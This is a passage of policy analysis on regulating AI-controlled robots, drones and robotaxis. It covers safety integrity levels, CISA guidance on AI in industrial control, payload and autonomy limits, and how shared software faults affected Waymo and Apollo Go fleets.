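A speed limit protects people only if the equipment that enforces it works. Engineers rate this reliability with safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, level 1 allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

According to IBF Solutions, the revised robot standard recommends a level for each safety function. An emergency stop, which a person triggers, should meet level 1. A protective stop, which a safety device triggers, should meet level 2, as should the function that holds a robot to its reduced speed. Reduced speed is at most 250 millimetres per second, at which an arm moves about six centimetres before a person can react. Designers may choose a different level if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

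The levels apply to the safety function, not the AI model. It would be extremely hard to show that a vision-language-action model makes less than one dangerous mistake in a million hours. It is much easier to show this for a simple circuit that slows the arm whatever the model commands. A major advantage of limiting physical power is therefore that the regulator doesn't have to understand the model.

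An integrity level describes how often a function fails by accident, though, so it is a poor guide to how well the function resists deliberate tampering. A function can also be reliable but unsuited to the hazard. The worker struck by a robot arm in 2019 had closed the interlocked door behind them, so the interlock may have worked as designed.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power is often a good way to make a fixed robot arm safe, provided its brakes hold it in position. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists loss of power and holding position among the topics the robot standard covers. A walking robot, however, needs power to stay upright and may fall on someone if its power is cut.

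If a 70-kilogram humanoid robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.8), although only part of that would reach a person underneath. Walking at 1 metre per second, the same robot has 35 joules of kinetic energy, less than the 250-gram drone, so a rule based only on kinetic energy would badly underestimate the danger.

A humanoid could sit or crouch before it shuts down, or people could stay far enough away that it can't fall on them. Sitting down safely requires the balance controller to keep working during the emergency, so the controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a neural network, the manufacturer can no longer leave the AI out of its safety case and has to show that the network is reliable enough.

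### What may AI command in a power station?

In industrial plants, the most important part of actuator authority may be whether an action can be undone. Government agencies from seven countries addressed this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment in places such as dams and wastewater plants.

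The guidance divides a plant's systems into levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office networks at the top. Small predictive models are typical of the lower levels, where some local controllers already use them, for example to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Large language models are usually in the office networks. The models closest to the machinery are therefore often the furthest below the compute thresholds.

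CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person approves its decisions or can intervene in them. It advises even more strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions, because these models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also says operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI performs badly.

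CISA's example of a predictive maintenance system shows how much the harm a model can cause depends on its permissions. The model reads data from an industrial generator and recommends when to service it, but has no write access to the equipment. If it is wrong, the company might replace a part too early. If the company let the same model shut the generator down, a mistake could cut off electricity before anyone noticed, even though the model's training compute would be the same.

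Human approval has weaknesses too. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that people who rely on AI may forget how to run a plant by hand. Approval works for a decision that can wait ten minutes, such as whether to replace a pump, but people have to set limits in advance for decisions that take milliseconds.

Guidance on AI agents followed on 1 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from four other countries. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and classifying their actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under the guidance, a person should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.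 The guidance mainly covers office computing actions, such as deleting records, but the same classification would suit actions that control valves and motors.

The US standards agency NIST is planning more detailed advice for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which respond to a given fault the same way every time. Neither NIST's advice nor CISA's guidance creates a legal trigger, because CISA's is voluntary and NIST's was still a proposal in April 2026.

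### How well would the trigger work?

Regulators can measure most of a machine's physical power before it goes on sale. A laboratory can weigh a drone, measure its speed and crash it into a test dummy, and the results do not depend on whether its model took 10^16 or 10^26 FLOP to train. The manufacturer can also roughly predict the results when it chooses the motors, so it can plan for the rules.

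The trigger would also place duties on whoever connects a model to a machine, because a language model has no actuator authority until then. New York's law does not cover a robot maker that only rents a model, but a rule based on physical power would cover the finished robot.

But buyers can change a machine after the test. EU and American drone rules count the payload's mass, and the FAA requires instructions that list which modifications keep a Category 2 or 3 drone within its limits. However, mass is a poor guide to the harm a payload can do. The 900-gram drone has 162 joules of kinetic energy at 19 metres per second, while 100 grams of TNT releases about 420,000 joules. Robots have a similar problem, because a knife in the gripper makes the same force far more dangerous.

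Limits that exist only in software are even easier to change. If a drone's motors can push it to 30 metres per second and its software holds it to 19, an update could remove the limit without adding any weight. Regulators could test what the hardware can do instead, but drones need spare thrust to cope with wind, so this would put many harmless products in a stricter class. As a compromise, regulators could accept a software limit only if it runs on a separate, locked component with a suitable integrity level.

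The trigger's most serious weakness is that a machine can be dangerous without much physical power of its own. A 200-gram drone that is good at recognising vehicles could find targets and send their positions to an artillery unit. A rule based on the drone's energy, force or speed would class it as low-risk, because it would carry no weapon and barely hurt anyone it hit.

### Counting payload and autonomy together

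One remedy is to consider both how much a machine can carry and how much it can do without a person. EU drone law already does something like this. A class C4 drone can weigh almost 25 kilograms but must not be capable of automatic control, except to help keep it stable or deal with a lost radio link. A class C3 drone can weigh as much and fly itself, but must broadcast its identity and position, warn the pilot about restricted airspace and protect its control link against unauthorised access.

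A legislature could extend this by lowering the permitted payload as autonomy increases. A drone that a pilot steers for the whole flight might be allowed to lift several kilograms without special approval. A drone that can recognise a vehicle and steer itself into the target might need approval to lift anything heavier than its own camera. As with missiles, the rule should count the maximum weight a drone can lift, since it may later carry a different payload from the one it is sold with.

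This rule would cover the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, which carried explosives and, by Ukraine's account, picked its own target. It would also cover many farm drones, because they lift heavy tanks and fly routes automatically. It could exempt them by counting only autonomy used to find and approach people or vehicles, not autonomy used to follow a planned route. The 200-gram scout would still be exempt unless the law set the permitted payload for such autonomy at zero. Payload would then no longer matter, and the trigger would be a capability test.

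Autonomy is also much harder to check than payload, because a buyer can add recognition software after the sale. Manufacturers could lock their flight controllers against outside software, which would stop some careless or unskilled users. But it would also hinder researchers who need to install their own software, and an armed group could still build a drone from separate parts.

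## Can rules depend on how many units run the same model?

A driving model's training compute is the same whether a company runs it in one car or 10,000, so a compute threshold cannot distinguish between the two cases. A rule based on fleet size, meaning the number of machines that run the same model or take orders from the same system, could distinguish between them.

The number of machines affects the danger in two ways. Many machines can together do something that one could not, such as overwhelm an air defence. A single fault can also make many of them fail at the same time (a common-mode failure).

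### Many drones at once

Suppose an air defence unit can engage 20 drones at a time and shoots down 80 per cent of those it engages. If 30 drones arrive one by one, about six get through. If all 30 arrive together, about 14 get through: the ten that the unit can't engage and about four of the other 20. This works even if the drones don't communicate, as long as somebody launches them on a common timetable.

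Russia launches drones in groups, as it did in Zaporizhzhia and in the 2 December attack on Kyiv. The Zaporizhzhia drones apparently transmitted no radio signals, so they could not have coordinated by radio in flight.

Ukraine has also shown that one person can direct several drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers by hand only in the final minutes.

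The ministry describes the system as a way to deliver cargo and does not mention strikes. It says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but does not give the number of drones per operator.

If a person has to steer each drone at the end of its flight, one operator can't land several at once. Suppose a flight takes 40 minutes and the operator steers for the last four. One person could keep ten drones in the air, but only if they arrived at least four minutes apart. The operator could make many more deliveries in a day than by steering every flight from start to finish, but could not bring ten drones to the same place at once. If software also handled the final minutes, as terminal guidance already does in some attack drones, that limit would disappear.

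Russia's long-range drones use a mesh network, in which each radio can pass data to several others and the route changes as the drones move. The network starts at ground stations near the front or along Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, told Moroziuk that this was "15-year-old consumer technology" and that the hard part was making it work over long distances with everything moving.

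The radios in a mesh network coordinate automatically, but a pilot still decides where each drone goes. The network carries the pilot's commands to the drones and their video back.

Drones that coordinated among themselves would divide up the work without a person or a central planner, for example by agreeing which drone should search each street. Neither system does this. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the swarm tested near Chasiv Yar comes closest to being evidence of it from the war, but it does not establish that the drones exchanged any information. In the laboratory, the racing drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained responded to each other's movements, but they were competing and had the help of motion capture.

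### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails a day. If the machines instead fail only through a shared fault, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of disabling all of them at once, the average is still one failure a day.

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
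|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | Practically zero | 96% |
| How often ten or more fail in a day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 27 years |
| Failures on that day | Almost always ten or eleven | 10,000 |

A regulator looking at one year's records would see about 365 failures in the first fleet and very probably none in the second. The second would look much safer, although its worst day is far worse. A good accident record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no rare shared fault.

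The harm may also grow faster than the number of failures. A crew that can collect 20 broken machines a day could keep up with failures in the first fleet, but would need 500 days to collect all the machines broken by the shared fault.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and a shared fault rarely disables every machine at once. It usually has no effect until a machine meets a particular condition, such as a flooded road, so the number that fail together depends on how many meet that condition at the same time.

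### What robotaxi recalls reveal

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, provides some of the best evidence on shared faults, because American companies have to report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each report gives the number of vehicles involved and the estimated percentage with the defect. The estimate was 100% for the 1,212 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and for two recalls of more than 3,700 vehicles each in 2026. Waymo's cars run common software, so a software fault in one car is usually present in the others.

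On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All 3,871 recalled vehicles had the same defect, but only about 0.2 per cent of them drove into the construction lanes that day.

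Shared software also helps a company correct thousands of vehicles soon after one makes a mistake, which nobody can do with human drivers. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo that same day restricted where and when all 3,791 affected vehicles could drive.

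The repairs do not always work. Waymo began updating its cars to fix the construction-zone problem on 16 June and finished by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It took its cars off freeways and issued a new recall, which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

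An update can also introduce a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, lists the affected software as the releases from 20 August 2025 until the one on 5 November. The problem may have continued after that release. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's fix failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

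Other companies have similar problems. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) describes a fault that one large fire could trigger in every Zoox robotaxi nearby.

This doesn't mean that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. But that figure is an average, and a fleet with a very good average could still have many serious crashes on a single day.

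### When whole fleets stop

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure. Nobody was injured, though Tech Brew (2026) mentions some collisions.

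Tech Brew attributes the stoppage to robotaxis' dependence on centralised cloud systems. This is plausible, but according to FintecDaily (2026), Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in September, when it had partly restarted the service in Wuhan's suburbs. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. An industry source suggested that a safety check had stopped the cars deliberately. If so, each car may have worked as designed, since stopping is often the safest response when a single car runs into trouble. But it is a poor response when 100 cars stop on busy expressways.

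In San Francisco, the cause was outside the fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says, in a passage quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some had to wait.

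For example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help twice in a 20-hour day, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, fewer than two workers are busy, so a staff of five is more than enough for the average load. But if all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits more than three hours.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. According to the Stanford CIS article, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move one before they could free the next. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

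Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again in July 2026, this time in holiday traffic. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling cars ran out of charge and blocked the roads for hours. Testing one car on a track would probably not have revealed any of these problems, because they depended on many cars being in trouble at once.

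Security flaws can cause common-mode failures too, because robots of one make often share software. If the robots can communicate with each other, an intrusion could also spread from one to the next. The failure rate from past accidents is a poor measure of this risk, because an intruder can choose the worst moment to attack, while accidental faults happen by chance.

### What do regulators count now?

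The user thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act do not count machines, so a logistics company with 5,000 robots might count as a single business user.

American recall reports include the number of machines, but a company must issue a recall if there is a safety defect, whatever the size of its fleet. Waymo decided on the flood recall after a single incident.

Regulators have nevertheless responded to robotaxi failures by restricting whole fleets. California banned all of Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". If human drivers had entered the construction zones, the state could have punished only those drivers, but banning individual robotaxis would achieve little because the rest of the fleet has the same software.

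China suspended new robotaxi approvals a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage and had resumed them by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A freeze on approvals limits how fast fleets can grow, but it also holds back companies that had no part in the failure.

Drone regulators face the same issue. In SORA, the drone risk assessment method, the ground risk class does not rise with the number of drones. It therefore does not account for the risk that a shared fault could bring down many of them at once.

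In the United States, a proposed FAA rule called Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to allow more drones in emergency response, inspection and logistics. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for a final version.

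Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances. Ryan also notes that a government audit found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. If thousands of drones used the same software to detect other aircraft, one fault in it could affect them all.

### Would fleet size work as a trigger?

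Fleet size is fairly easy to measure when a company keeps its machines connected, as Waymo does. Fleets also grow gradually, so regulators can add requirements in steps. Waymo's recalls covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure included only cars with older software, but a regulator would have had time to require more testing before the fleet reached 4,000.

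One useful rule would require companies to install updates on a few machines first. If Waymo started with 1 per cent of its fleet, a bad update would reach about 45 cars instead of 4,488. This works best for faults that appear quickly. If a fault occurred on average once every 1,000 days of driving per car, a week's trial with 45 cars would have only about a 27 per cent chance of revealing it. Once the update was installed across the full fleet, the fault would cause four or five incidents a day.

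Rules could also require large operators to show what happens if all their machines lose their connection or request help at the same time. Staged updates do not protect against these failures.

A regulator would still have to choose a number, and a national total can be misleading. About 100 stopped cars caused serious disruption in Wuhan. If Apollo Go had spread them evenly over the 28 cities it serves, each city would have had fewer than four. Counting the machines in one city, or on one road network, would measure this danger better.

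The most obvious weakness of a fleet-size trigger is that a single machine can kill. The robot arm that injured a worker in 2019 would have been just as dangerous if it had been the only one of its kind, and the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would have been just as deadly if it had flown alone. A rule that starts at 1,000 machines would cover neither. Fleet size can therefore justify extra duties for large fleets, but small fleets should still have to meet basic safety rules.

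Companies could also split their fleets. If the duties started at 1,000 vehicles, an operator with 4,500 could divide them among five subsidiaries with 900 each, all using the same software. Legislators can deal with this by counting affiliated companies together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue. That would not help if the five companies were independent and bought their software from the same supplier.

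### Whose machines should count?

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 warehouse robots to 200 companies, 50 to each. A software company supplies and updates the model that controls them, and does the same for four other manufacturers with 10,000 robots each. The fleet then has 50, 10,000 or 50,000 robots, depending on whether the law counts by buyer, manufacturer or software company. The table compares this case with Waymo's fleet and with 500 hobbyists who each build one drone using the same published software.

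| Case | Per operator | Per manufacturer | Per update server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | 4,488 | 4,488 | 4,488 |
| Warehouse robots | 50 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Homemade drones | 1 | 1 | None |

Waymo's row is simple because the company owns the cars and both makes and updates the driving system. (Other companies build the cars, but NHTSA's reports list Waymo as the manufacturer of the recalled equipment.) For most robots, different companies probably fill these roles.

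Counting by operator makes sense for failures that depend on how an operator runs its fleet. The operator decides how many remote workers to employ, where the machines go and when to charge them, so it could have prepared for San Francisco's blackout or holiday traffic. But in the warehouse example, no operator has more than 50 robots, and the operators may not know that 49,950 other robots have the same fault.

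A rule that counts robots by manufacturer would cover a faulty brake or sensor that a company had fitted to all 10,000 of its robots. The manufacturer can also change the design. But it may not know how many are still in use, and it may not be able to fix a model that another company supplies.

Counting the machines that share an update server comes closest to measuring how far one software fault could spread, because it includes every machine that a single bad update, or an intruder in control of the server, could reach. If the law included live commands as well as updates, this count would also cover a language model in a data centre that controlled many makes of robot over the internet. To prevent evasion, the law would have to treat servers that send out the same software as one server.

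Even this method would miss machines that never connect to anything. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently carried all its software on board, and Russia could have loaded identical copies onto any number of others before launch. Anyone can also copy MonoRace's published code without the Delft team knowing. A law could require the publisher to test the software before releasing it, but it could not base that duty on how many copies are in use, because nobody would know.
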